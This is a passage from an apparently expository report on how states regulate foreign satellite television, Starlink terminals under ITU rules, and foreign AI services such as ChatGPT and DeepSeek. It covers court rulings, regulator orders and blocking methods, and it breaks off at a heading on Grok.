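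Nine days later Eutelsat dropped the channel anyway. Eutelsat (2012) said it wanted to avoid criminal liability as an accomplice to terrorism. In *TV satellite operator usurps court's prerogative to silence Kurdish TV station*, Reporters Without Borders objected that Eutelsat had done what the court had declined to do, and while an appeal was still pending. That was true, but the court had refused on a technical point, not because it thought the channel should continue. In July 2013 an appeal court raised the fine to 5 million kroner and withdrew the licence, and Roj TV declared bankruptcy the following month. In *Roj TV A/S v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected Roj TV's complaint, finding that the company had used freedom of expression to support violence.

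In October 2016 Turkey's broadcasting regulator went directly to Eutelsat, which removed two more Kurdish channels, Med Nuçe and Newroz TV. AFP's *Turkey forces Kurdish TV channel off air in Europe* (2016) quoted Eutelsat's head, Rodolphe Belmer, as saying that the company had to obey the Turkish authorities because it was present in Turkey. *End of broadcasts* (Dick, 2016) reported that the company also cited the convention on transfrontier television. But the convention lets a state suspend a channel only on its own territory, and Eutelsat had cut the channels off for viewers in every country.

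In November, a Paris commercial court ordered Eutelsat to restore both channels. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, the court held that the power to cut off Med Nuçe belonged to the Belgian regulator, not Eutelsat. The country-of-origin rule thus protected Med Nuçe against the satellite operator as well as against foreign governments, but only after the channel had lost about six weeks of broadcasting.

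### Lithuania and Russian-language television

In 2015 Lithuania used the formal exception to suspend RTR Planeta, a Russian state channel under Swedish jurisdiction, for three months because of incitement to hatred. The Commission accepted the suspension.

The following year it tried a milder measure against NTV Mir Lithuania, a mostly Russian-language channel for Lithuanian viewers. Baltic Media Alliance, a company registered in Britain, ran the channel under a British licence, although most of the programmes came from Russia. According to Courthouse News, Lithuania's broadcasting commission objected to a programme that made false statements about Lithuanian and Latvian collaboration in the Holocaust and about supposed neo-Nazi policies in the Baltic states. In May 2016 the commission ordered that, for twelve months, cable and internet distributors offer the channel only in packages that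 cost extra.

Baltic Media Alliance argued that this was a restriction on retransmission, which would have required Lithuania to follow the directive's suspension procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 4 July 2019. Lithuania had regulated how companies distributed the channel, and anyone who paid for the package could still watch it. The Court's *A Member State may, for reasons of public policy* (2019) adds that such rules must not prevent the retransmission itself.

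The Court's reasoning follows the Roj TV judgment, but the effect on the audience was greater. The German measure did not affect home viewing, whereas Lithuania's order meant viewers had to pay for the channel, and many casual viewers will not pay for another package. The Court did not have to decide how high a price would amount to a ban. A receiving state can therefore reduce a foreign channel's audience considerably by restricting how it is distributed, without counting earlier infringements or asking the Commission.

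### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, banned RT and Sputnik, two Russian state-controlled media groups. *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU* (Kukava, 2022) lists RT's English, British, German, French and Spanish services. The ban initially ran until 31 July 2022, but the Council has repeatedly extended it and added other Russian outlets.

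The Council adopted the ban as a foreign policy sanction rather than under broadcasting law. Such sanctions need the agreement of all member states. The Council justified the ban by arguing that Russia was using the outlets for propaganda in support of its aggression. The sanction suspended the outlets' licences and prohibited companies from carrying their content, or helping to carry it, by cable, satellite, internet connection, app or video platform. It applied regardless of the programme, any earlier infringements or the country where an outlet was based.

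RT's German service had already tried to use the country-of-origin rule. It started satellite broadcasts in December 2021 with a licence from Serbia, a party to the convention. German regulators prohibited the service in February 2022 because they considered the real broadcaster to be a Berlin company, which had no German licence.

RT France, which had a French licence, challenged the EU's ban a week after the Council imposed it. Under the directive, only the French regulator Arcom could have acted against its programmes, and the other member states would have had to admit them. RT France argued that the Council had no power to ban a broadcaster and had violated the company's freedom of expression, right to be heard and freedom to do business. On 30 March, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending (Inforrm, 2022).

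The General Court, which hears such cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice, rejected the whole challenge on 27 July 2022. It held that the Council could impose sanctions even though Arcom had the power to punish a broadcaster for its content. It added that the EU could apply the ban more uniformly than national authorities could (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). The court accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of expression, but considered it proportionate because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France had supported the invasion in its coverage. RT France closed in January 2023, after the French authorities had frozen its bank accounts.

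The RT case is the best evidence for critics who think the country-of-origin rule fails against hostile states. The rule relies on the home state to supervise a channel in good faith and to have some control over the people who run it. A Russian company can meet the formal test with an office in London or Stockholm while taking editorial direction from Moscow. In an emergency, the EU had to set the system aside and have governments decide instead.

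Defenders of the rule can point to Lithuania's suspension of RTR Planeta and to the faster procedure for public security that the EU added in 2018. They can add that the directive also reaches channels from outside the EU. In December 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suspended Arcom's refusal to act against three Russian channels on Eutelsat's satellites, and Arcom then ordered Eutelsat to stop carrying them. These tools work, but a government has to use them channel by channel. The ban on RT was much quicker, but it restricted free expression. The European Federation of Journalists argued in 2022 that closing whole outlets was a poor way to fight disinformation. The ministers could ban RT by agreeing that it served an aggressor, without identifying a harmful programme as a regulator must.

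### Why agreement was possible in Europe

The common market gave governments a reason to agree. Television companies wanted a European advertising market, and the founding treaty already required members to open their service markets to one another. The treaty also made votes binding. Belgium and Denmark voted against the 1989 directive but had to apply it, whereas the states that lost the 1982 UN vote could ignore the result.

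Members could also accept each other's supervision because their laws were similar. All twelve were democracies that restricted pornography and racial hatred on television, so each gave up little by trusting the others to supervise these subjects. They shared the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, which decided the Autronic case on satellite dishes in 1990. The directive's preamble describes the free movement of broadcasts as a specific form of the freedom of expression protected by the convention. At the UN, by contrast, the Soviet Union and the United States could both endorse freedom of information and mean opposite things by it.

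Under EU law, unlike under the UN principles, a receiving state can refuse a service only on listed grounds, and the Commission and then the Court of Justice can overrule a refusal. These limits made a right of refusal acceptable to governments that had rejected one at the UN.

Turkey met only some of these conditions. It had accepted the human rights court and joined the convention on transfrontier television, but it was outside the common market for services, and the EU's Court of Justice had no authority over its disputes with Britain or Denmark. It also disagreed sharply with both countries about what speech about the Kurds was acceptable. Turkey therefore relied on diplomatic pressure and on requests to regulators and satellite companies. Sharing a human rights court was not enough by itself to settle these disputes. It is hard to say whether giving the Court of Justice authority over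 them would have been enough, since Turkey and the EU members disagreed about what counts as terrorism on television.

The convention has also become dated. The Council of Europe's draft *Revision of the European Convention on Transfrontier Television* (2009) would have extended the convention to other audiovisual services. Governments abandoned the draft after the European Commission insisted that only the EU, not its individual members, could negotiate on the subject.

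## Are today's satellite services kept out of countries that refuse them?

Satellite services stay out of countries that refuse them only when the operator, or a government responsible for it, chooses to keep them out. Binding ITU rules require satellite internet services to have the receiving state's authorisation, and an operator can find and disable the terminals in a particular country. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, reportedly switched off the terminals in Uganda within a day of being asked. Iran has been making the same request since 2023. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has largely agreed with Iran on the law, but it cannot force anyone to comply.

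### Why a satellite terminal needs a licence

Unlike a television dish, a satellite internet terminal transmits as well as receives. When a Starlink user opens a web page, the terminal sends the request at about 14 gigahertz to a satellite overhead. The satellite forwards it to a ground station connected to the internet, either directly or by laser through other satellites, and the page returns the same way. The ground station can be in another country, so a government can't cut off the service by closing a station on its own territory.

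Governments license transmitters because one badly run transmitter can disrupt many people's reception. Under No. 18.1 of the Radio Regulations, no private person or company may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government of the country "to which the station in question is subject". A satellite internet terminal on a roof in Tehran therefore needs Iran's permission. In 1982 most UN members wanted a similar right to refuse satellite television, but they got only a recommendation. The right to refuse satellite internet is in a treaty, and it applies because the terminal transmits, whatever the user reads or watches.

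Starlink's beams can also follow a border much more closely than those of television satellites. Its satellites orbit roughly 500 kilometres up, and SpaceX divides the ground into cells about 24 kilometres across. A beam 2.75 degrees wide covers one cell from that height, but from geostationary orbit it would cover a circle about 1,700 kilometres across. About 4,000 cells would cover Iran, and SpaceX could leave them out of its schedule. Border cells are harder to exclude because they may contain lawful customers in the neighbouring country, but SpaceX can also use the position that each terminal calculates by satellite navigation.

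### What the rules require of each side

Two ITU resolutions add to No. 18.1. Governments adopted Resolution 22 in 2019 to deal with unauthorised terminals, and revised it in 2023. Resolution 25 dates from the 1990s, when companies were planning the first worldwide satellite telephone networks.

| Text | State where the terminal is | State responsible for the satellite system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
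| Article 18 | Decides whether to license the terminal | As the Board reads it, must stop transmissions from terminals in countries that have not authorised them | Must not transmit without a licence |
| Resolution 22 | Must take all appropriate action, as far as it is able, to stop unauthorised terminals | Must limit use to authorised terminals as far as practicable, and cooperate as far as possible when another state reports a problem | No direct duty, but its government has to secure its help |
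| Resolution 25 | Decides whether to authorise the service | Must ensure, when licensing a system, that people can use it only from countries that have authorised it | Bound through its licence |

Under Resolution 22, the complaining state has to look for terminals on its own territory, and the notifying administration has to help once it receives a complaint. The resolution does not mention locating terminals from space or switching them off remotely, and most of the later dispute was about whether it requires these measures anyway.

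### Iran's complaint

Starlink came to Iran during the protests of 2022, after the US Treasury had eased sanctions to let companies offer Iranians more internet services. Smugglers brought in the terminals, and the subscriptions used addresses abroad. Iran had not licensed the service and had received no application for a licence. It complained about Norway because SpaceX had registered the relevant satellites through Norway, with the United States listed as an "associated administration".

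The case first came before the Board in March 2023. According to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, Iran reported unauthorised satellite internet but gave no details of its investigation. The Board asked for those details and reminded Norway of its duties. By the summer Iran had measurements showing that a terminal inside the country could connect to an internet exchange abroad. Norway had not replied to a letter of 1 June from the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau. The Board was still unsure whether the transmissions counted as unauthorised, so it asked how Iran had run the tests and whether the subscription had an Iranian address.

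Iran answered in time for the October meeting. The Board then concluded that providing the service from a territory that had not authorised it was a direct contravention of Article 18 and both resolutions. It added that an operator could not discharge its responsibility by forbidding such use in its terms of service. It asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately.

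The United States and Norway gave their main answers in March 2024. They said that Starlink's contracts and systems already restricted service by account address and terminal number. The United States also argued that an operator could not practicably verify the location of every terminal, and Norway argued that Resolution 25 applied only to satellite telephones on frequencies below 3 gigahertz. SpaceX had closed the accounts and permanently disabled the terminals that Iran had identified, but Starlink still worked in Iran.

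Norway's point about frequencies was weak, because the operative part of Resolution 25 covers fixed, mobile and transportable terminals and sets no frequency limit. The American point conflicted with evidence from Iran, where people who used Starlink received a warning message in English and Persian. The Board reasoned that a system that sends them this message must be checking where they are.

### Did the operator have to find the terminals itself?

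In June 2024 the Board pointed out that SpaceX had disabled only the terminals Iran reported, although the company had cut off service by location in several other countries that had not authorised the service. Iran said it could not detect every terminal. The terminals are small and portable, and the country is large and mountainous. They also send most of their signal towards the sky, so an inspector on the ground has to be close to one to notice it.

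That November the Board narrowed its demand. Operators did not have to track terminals that other countries had licensed, or remove a country from their coverage. But once a state reported unauthorised transmissions, the operator had to act as far as practicable, even if the state could not supply a list of terminals.

Norway and the United States next argued that nobody had provided evidence that unauthorised terminals were operating. The Board rejected this in March 2025, citing reliable reports that many were. It also concluded that an operator able to locate terminals "was required to disable" those working without authorisation. In *ITU board rejects US, Norwegian claims*, de Selding called some of the governments' comments "obviously disingenuous" and observed that the ITU can respond to such comments only by inviting further clarification, which takes many months.

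In July 2025, the Board explained its legal reasoning more fully. It conceded that Resolution 22 does not explicitly require remote deactivation, but found an implied duty to use any means available and necessary to resolve the matter. The governments at the 2019 conference had expected that the notifying administration might have to intervene if the complaining state's own efforts failed, and they had put no limit on the means. By the July meeting, several operators had also told an ITU working group how they disabled unauthorised terminals.

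By November Norway was no longer arguing only about what was practicable. It was unwilling to impose the Board's decisions on the operator without an explicit requirement in the rules, and it thought the Board had no mandate to interpret the 2019 conference's intent. The Board replied that SpaceX had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area. The Board did not name the area, but SpaceX had announced in October that it had cut off that number near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

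The Board's case is very strong on the facts and good but less secure on the text. A notifying administration that must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" can hardly say it has done so while its operator leaves an available remedy unused. As the Board noted, Iran could not fulfil its own duty if it first had to find every terminal. The counterargument is that governments can write an explicit rule when they want one, as they did in 2023 with Resolution 123, which sets out how operators must confine terminals aboard ships and aircraft to authorised territory. The Board accepted in July 2026 that it could not extend that framework through Resolution 22 without a decision by a conference.

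Resolution 22 also obliges Iran to do what it can on its own territory, and the Board noted several times that Iran had described the difficulties of searching but not any searches it had carried out. The Board still held that this did not release Norway from its duty.

### The decisions of March and July 2026

In March 2026 Norway did not respond. The Board found that Norway's actions did not comply with Article 18 or the two resolutions. It noted with grave concern that there had been no progress in three years and strongly urged Norway and the United States to have SpaceX disable the terminals immediately.

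Its demand to the United States needed a new legal basis. In 2023 and 2024 it had addressed the United States as Norway's associated administration, but in November 2025 it had concluded that this status is only informational and carries no obligations. It now relied on the fact that the United States had itself brought frequencies into use for satellite systems that support Starlink. The United States was therefore a notifying administration with the same duties as Norway.

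The United States answered that the Board was exceeding its mandate under Article 14 of the ITU's Constitution, and that its decisions went beyond the spirit and intent of the Radio Regulations. The Board relied on No. 96 of the Constitution, which makes it responsible for matters that the ITU's rules of procedure cannot resolve. This is a sound basis for considering the case, but the governments that wrote Resolution 22 can overrule the Board's reading of it at their next conference.

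ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that two more Iranian documents arrived after the meeting had begun and that the Board deferred them. One member, Beaumier, thought much of their content fell outside the Board's mandate.

The Board also concluded that it has no authority to suspend a satellite system's frequency assignments for a violation of Resolution 22 by the system's notifying administration. Iran asked for a suspension again at the next meeting, from 29 June to 3 July 2026. According to the ITU, neither Norway nor the United States replied to Iran's submission, and the Board repeated its demands and its conclusion that it could not suspend the assignments.

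At that same meeting, the Board ordered a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, deleted from the ITU's register because China had not answered requests to prove that the network was still in use. The Board has a rule for deleting unused registrations, but no corresponding rule for a system with millions of users that operates in a country without permission.

Even after a suspension, Starlink's satellites could continue to transmit, but SpaceX would lose some of its protection against interference from later systems. That loss would still be a serious threat to the company, because its competitors are planning thousands of satellites. But it would affect Starlink's customers in every country, including those that have licensed the service, so a suspension would be a crude remedy for a breach in one country.

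### Why Uganda succeeded

Starlink had no licence in Uganda either, and people there were using imported terminals registered elsewhere. In early January 2026, about two weeks before a general election, Uganda's communications regulator asked for the service to stop. SpaceX reportedly disabled every terminal in the country within a day, without requiring a decision from the Board or a list of terminals.

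The same ITU rules apply to Uganda and Iran, and SpaceX has the same technical means in both, but its commercial and political position differs. SpaceX wanted to enter the Ugandan market and needed a licence from the regulator that made the request. American sanctions rule out ordinary business in Iran, so SpaceX has no prospect of a licence there.

The US government also wants Iranians to have Starlink. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US government had smuggled about 6,000 terminals into Iran after the Iranian authorities crushed protests. It is also one of the operator's largest customers, so the operator has little reason to switch the terminals off. Norway would have to act against the operator over the objections of its most important ally. These motives are inferred, since neither government has stated them to the Board. But the same remedy worked in Uganda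 in a day, so practicability cannot explain why it is unavailable in Iran after three years.

### What Iran did on its own

Iran has used some of the same measures against Starlink that it used against satellite television. Under a 2025 law, people who use unlicensed terminals face up to two years in prison, and importers face longer sentences. In March 2026, Iran's Intelligence Ministry said it had confiscated a considerable number of terminals. Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) blames the United States and Israel for sending them. Press TV is Iranian state media and calls Starlink an instrument of American intelligence, but the Wall Street Journal also reported that the United States smuggled terminals into Iran.

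The authorities also jammed the service. When they cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, Starlink users in several cities reported slow or broken connections. Amir Rashidi, who studies Iranian censorship at the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, estimated that the interference disrupted about 30 percent of Starlink's traffic at first and more than 80 percent in some places later. Jamming of satellite navigation signals was probably part of the cause. These signals are so weak on the ground that a modest transmitter can overpower them over a wide area, and a terminal that does not know its position has trouble finding the next satellite.

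This kind of jamming also misleads aircraft, ships and phones that use the same signals, and SpaceX can reduce its effect by changing the terminals' software. Jamming Starlink's own uplink is harder than jamming a television satellite, because Starlink's satellites move and a terminal switches to another within minutes.

Iran also returned to diplomacy on 4 October 2026, when its Foreign Ministry summoned Norway's ambassador. Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) quotes ministry official Pirkouhi as saying that Norway had taken no effective action despite repeated requests. He argued that the Board's decisions oblige Norway to prevent the transmissions, but the obligation comes from Article 18 and the resolutions, and the Board has found that Norway is not meeting it. *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian,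 2026), published on the website of an exiled Iranian opposition group, calls the dispute "unusual".

### The case for leaving the terminals on

The rule that protects Iran's control of its radio spectrum also helps its government isolate the population. During the shutdown of January 2026, Starlink was one of the few ways people could send out pictures of the killing of protesters. If Norway and the United States had complied with the Board's decisions, they would have closed that route. In Uganda, SpaceX had already cut off Starlink when the government ordered a shutdown of public internet access two days before the vote.

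Under ITU law, a state does not have to justify refusing a licence. It may even suspend international telecommunications altogether if it notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both Iran and Uganda have joined, does require a justification. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote in 2011 that generic bans on sites and systems are incompatible with it. A state can reasonably require a licence to prevent interference, but a government that refuses every licence and then cuts the remaining connections would find it very hard to meet the Covenant's test of necessity.

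A violation of the Covenant by Iran does not cancel Norway's duties under the Radio Regulations, however, and the Board has no authority to apply human rights law. Norway and the United States could have defended the terminals on grounds of freedom of expression and acknowledged that they were departing from an ITU rule. Instead, the arguments the Board recorded from them were mainly about practicability, evidence and the Board's powers. This was legally safer, but it left freedom of expression, the best reason for keeping the terminals on, largely out of the proceedings.

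Researchers at ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, also warn that stricter ITU rules would burden operators that already comply. A small company that serves only licensed markets might have to pay for tracking and reporting systems designed with Starlink in mind. This concern is reasonable, but its weight depends on the details, since several operators have told the ITU that they can already disable unauthorised terminals. The humanitarian objection is more serious, because a duty to switch off terminals on request would apply whether a government was protecting its spectrum or about to cut its people off.

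### Proposals for the 2027 conference

Only governments can change the Radio Regulations, and they will next do so at the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027. Agenda item 1.5 covers unauthorised terminals that communicate with satellites outside geostationary orbit, and Resolution 14, adopted in 2023, sets out the studies for it. The studies cover measures to limit these terminals and the service areas that operators register for their systems.

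Governments could make the Board's interpretation explicit by requiring operators to be able to locate terminals and disable them wherever a state has not authorised the service. This would remove Norway's main argument. The Board will also report to the conference on its difficulties in applying Resolution 22, and governments could then consider whether to add sanctions. Without sanctions, the rule would make Norway's breach harder to deny but would not give Iran a way to end it.

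An operator can now register a worldwide service area without asking the countries inside it. A stricter rule would include a country only if it had agreed. The similar right to be deleted from a television satellite's service area has had little effect on viewers, because the beam usually still has to cover the neighbouring countries. Starlink's small cells make that justification much weaker, but deletion alone would still not oblige the operator to stop serving the country.

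Russia and Iran have advocated stronger ITU action most openly. On 10 October 2026, Russian Foreign Ministry official Boris Vasilyev called for ITU decisions against the use of Starlink to interfere in other countries' affairs, according to *ITU Decisions Needed Amid Interference Via Starlink in Internal Affairs* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His wording goes further than the ITU's rules, which cover whether a terminal is authorised but not what its user does with it.

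The United States disputes the Board's reading of Resolution 22 and so has good reason to resist writing it into the treaty. Other governments may want the reform for more ordinary reasons, such as protecting licence fees, collecting taxes or keeping unlicensed transmitters away from their networks. If the reform is adopted, the United States and Norway could still sign the new rules with a declaration of how they interpret them, as Western governments did with the television plan in 1977.

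## How do foreign AI systems enter a country, and how have governments blocked them?

Most foreign AI systems reach people over the internet, and a government that wants to keep one out usually needs a company's help. In 2023 the American company OpenAI complied with an Italian order and withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks because it wanted to keep its European customers. When Italy issued a similar order against DeepSeek in 2025, the Chinese company answered that it had never entered the Italian market. No government has found a way to recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

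### The routes and who can close them

Most people use a hosted model through its provider's app or website. The provider can refuse service to users who appear to be in a given country, which is called geoblocking, by looking up each visitor's internet address in a database that assigns addresses to countries. Users can get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another country so that the provider sees that server's address. Providers can also check the country of a user's phone number or bank card, but resellers supply foreign numbers and ready-made accounts.

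Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country. This stops new downloads there, but the app still works on phones that already have it, and the website stays available. Users can also get around the removal by changing the country of their store account or, on Android, by installing the app from a file. Payment firms can refuse to process subscriptions, but this doesn't affect free versions.

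Internet providers can block a website by refusing to translate its name into its numerical address, but users can avoid this by switching to another translation service, known as a DNS resolver. Providers can also block the numerical address itself, but unrelated websites often share it. Since early 2025, Spanish providers have blocked addresses to stop pirated football streams and have repeatedly cut off innocent websites. Chinese censors inspect the traffic itself for forbidden names. VPNs hide those names, so the censors also look for VPNs.

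The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how quickly people evaded Italy's ChatGPT ban by following the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Google searches and data from the Tor network, which conceals a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools for evading censorship. Some programmers may have gone back to their old methods, so the recovery does not prove that they all found a way around the ban.

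Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy searched scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They found that by August 2023, scientists used ChatGPT more in countries without legal access to it, including China and Russia, than in countries with access. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to use a chatbot, which could explain part of the difference. But the gap remained when the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language.

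A foreign model can also enter inside another company's product, which sends requests to the model through a programming interface. Customers may not know whose model answers them. The model's provider can cancel the company's access, and the receiving state can act against a company that has a local office. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that long chains of suppliers make it hard to decide who is responsible for harm. These chains also make it hard for a government to know which products to block.

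Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon resell access to many developers' models from their own data centres. They know who their business customers are and can cut off a customer, a country or a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI models while they run, and found that big commercial providers already operate the underlying technology for fifteen of them. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

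A government can require cloud companies to use local data centres, but it may still not control the operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment and 56 percent of the investment in projects with AI uses. These estimates are rough, because no operator could be identified for about half of the projects and public information on Chinese projects is scarce. Still, they suggest that in many countries the US government has power over the companies that run local data centres, even though the local government has power over the buildings.

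An internet provider can block a website that distributes open weights, but users can copy the files to other sites or carry them on a disk. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the full model requires expensive equipment, but DeepSeek also published much smaller versions that run on a laptop.

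AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites, can act in a country without having any users there. A person in Canada might tell an American agent to book rooms through hotel websites in Portugal. The website's owner can block the agent or require a login, the payment firm can refuse the card, and the provider can forbid its agent to use the site. These blocks depend on recognising the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the American company Perplexity over a shopping agent that, according to Amazon, presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Such an agent can run in the browser on the customer's computer, and the website then receives only the customer's internet address.

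### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order against the company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists among the original complaints that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI intended it for users over 13.

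The Italian order required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, but did not mention blocking. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI could comply only by closing the service there. It geoblocked Italy itself, so internet providers did not have to block the service.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training. The changes were modest, but one country's regulator had obtained them for the whole EU in four weeks.

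Punishing OpenAI took much longer and failed. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it and had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data. In March 2025 a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante had no longer been competent to decide the case.

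Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where that base is. This resembles the country-of-origin rule for European television, except that the authorities of other countries take part in decisions. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened its penalty case three weeks earlier.

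The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before the recognition, and said it had passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, whose members include the national authorities. The opinion says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires a European base before the final decision. It also says that this situation arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the court took to mean that it can also arise with ones that have ended.

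According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian Data Protection Authority's decision against OpenAI had been the only final GDPR penalty on generative AI in Europe. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the judge annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment therefore does not cast doubt on the temporary order of 2023, which was lawful to issue because OpenAI had no recognised base in the Union at the time. It does give foreign providers a reason to open an office in Europe, since they would then have one main supervisor.

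### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy used the same law against DeepSeek, but the company reacted differently. On 28 January 2025, when the app topped the download lists, the Garante asked the company how it handled personal data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. ANSA (2025) quoted the head of the Garante, Pasquale Stanzione, as saying he did not know whether his office had caused this.

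The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records the reply of the two companies behind DeepSeek, who said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the local stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this because Italians were plainly using the service, and ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The infringements it listed included providing a privacy policy only in English, storing data in China without the required safeguards, and failing to appoint a representative in the EU.

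On the day of the order, the Garante's staff found that the website still worked and that registered users could still log in. The Garante had addressed the order to the two companies in China, threatening fines and criminal penalties that Italy could hardly enforce there, and had given no instructions to Italian internet providers. That summer Italy's competition authority opened its own case because the chatbot did not warn Italian users clearly enough that it could invent facts. DeepSeek offered better warnings, and the authority closed the case around the end of the year. The company had claimed not to be in Italy, but it was evidently prepared to adjust its service for Italians when the demand was easy to meet.

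In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated from the beginning. In early February 2025 it appointed legal representatives there and admitted that it had partly neglected the country's data protection law (Pakistan Today, *South Korea suspends new downloads of DeepSeek AI app over privacy issues*, 2025). It removed its app from the Korean stores on 15 February. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, knew of no earlier case in which the company had voluntarily suspended its service. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available.

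The commission published its findings in April. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a cloud service belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the app's interface. The commission said sending the users' text was unnecessary, and DeepSeek said it had stopped on 10 March. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent, publish a privacy policy in Korean and obtain a legal basis for transfers abroad. DeepSeek also let users opt out of having their text used for training.

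New downloads of DeepSeek resumed in South Korea on 28 April, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the regulator had not yet been able to verify the deletion. DeepSeek's new policy named three companies in China and one in the United States that would receive users' data, and allowed users to refuse the transfer.

DeepSeek's interest in Korean customers partly explains the difference from Italy, but the regulators' demands also differed. The Korean regulator allowed data to go to China as long as users knew about it and could refuse. A European regulator has to ask whether the data would have protection in China equivalent to the EU's. A Chinese company cannot provide that protection by rewriting its privacy policy, because the problem is partly the powers of the Chinese authorities.

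On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop transferring user data to China, or meet the legal conditions for the transfers. The company did none of these. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, Kamp did not fine it because she could not have enforced a penalty in China. Her concern was realistic. France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have together fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million, and it has apparently paid none of it.

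The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced on 27 June that it had reported DeepSeek's app to the Apple and Google app stores as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content, and the platform must then examine the report and decide whether to act on it. Apple and Google both have subsidiaries in Ireland, so the EU can enforce its law against them.

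Apple and Google refused to block the app. The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the commissioner's annual report, says the office would lodge a complaint with both companies and might then begin a dispute settlement procedure. The report calls the method pragmatic, but by the end of 2025 the method had not removed the app from any phone or store.

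According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the law professor Theodore Christakis criticised the attempt because a report under Article 16 does not oblige a platform to remove anything and leaves Apple and Google to judge a difficult question of data protection law. He would use the Digital Services Act only against uncooperative companies without a European base, and then through a binding order under Article 9, which the platform could challenge in court. The proposal is sensible, and DeepSeek in Germany seems to be the kind of case it would cover.

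His other objection is less convincing. He argues that there was no illegal "transfer" because, under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users does not transfer it. But the Berlin office also said that DeepSeek passes the data to Chinese contractors, and the guidelines treat that step as a transfer when the company is subject to the GDPR.

Several governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, avoided these difficulties by banning DeepSeek only from government devices. A government can enforce such a ban itself because it controls the devices, but the ban does not affect the public's access.

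### Grok in Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia

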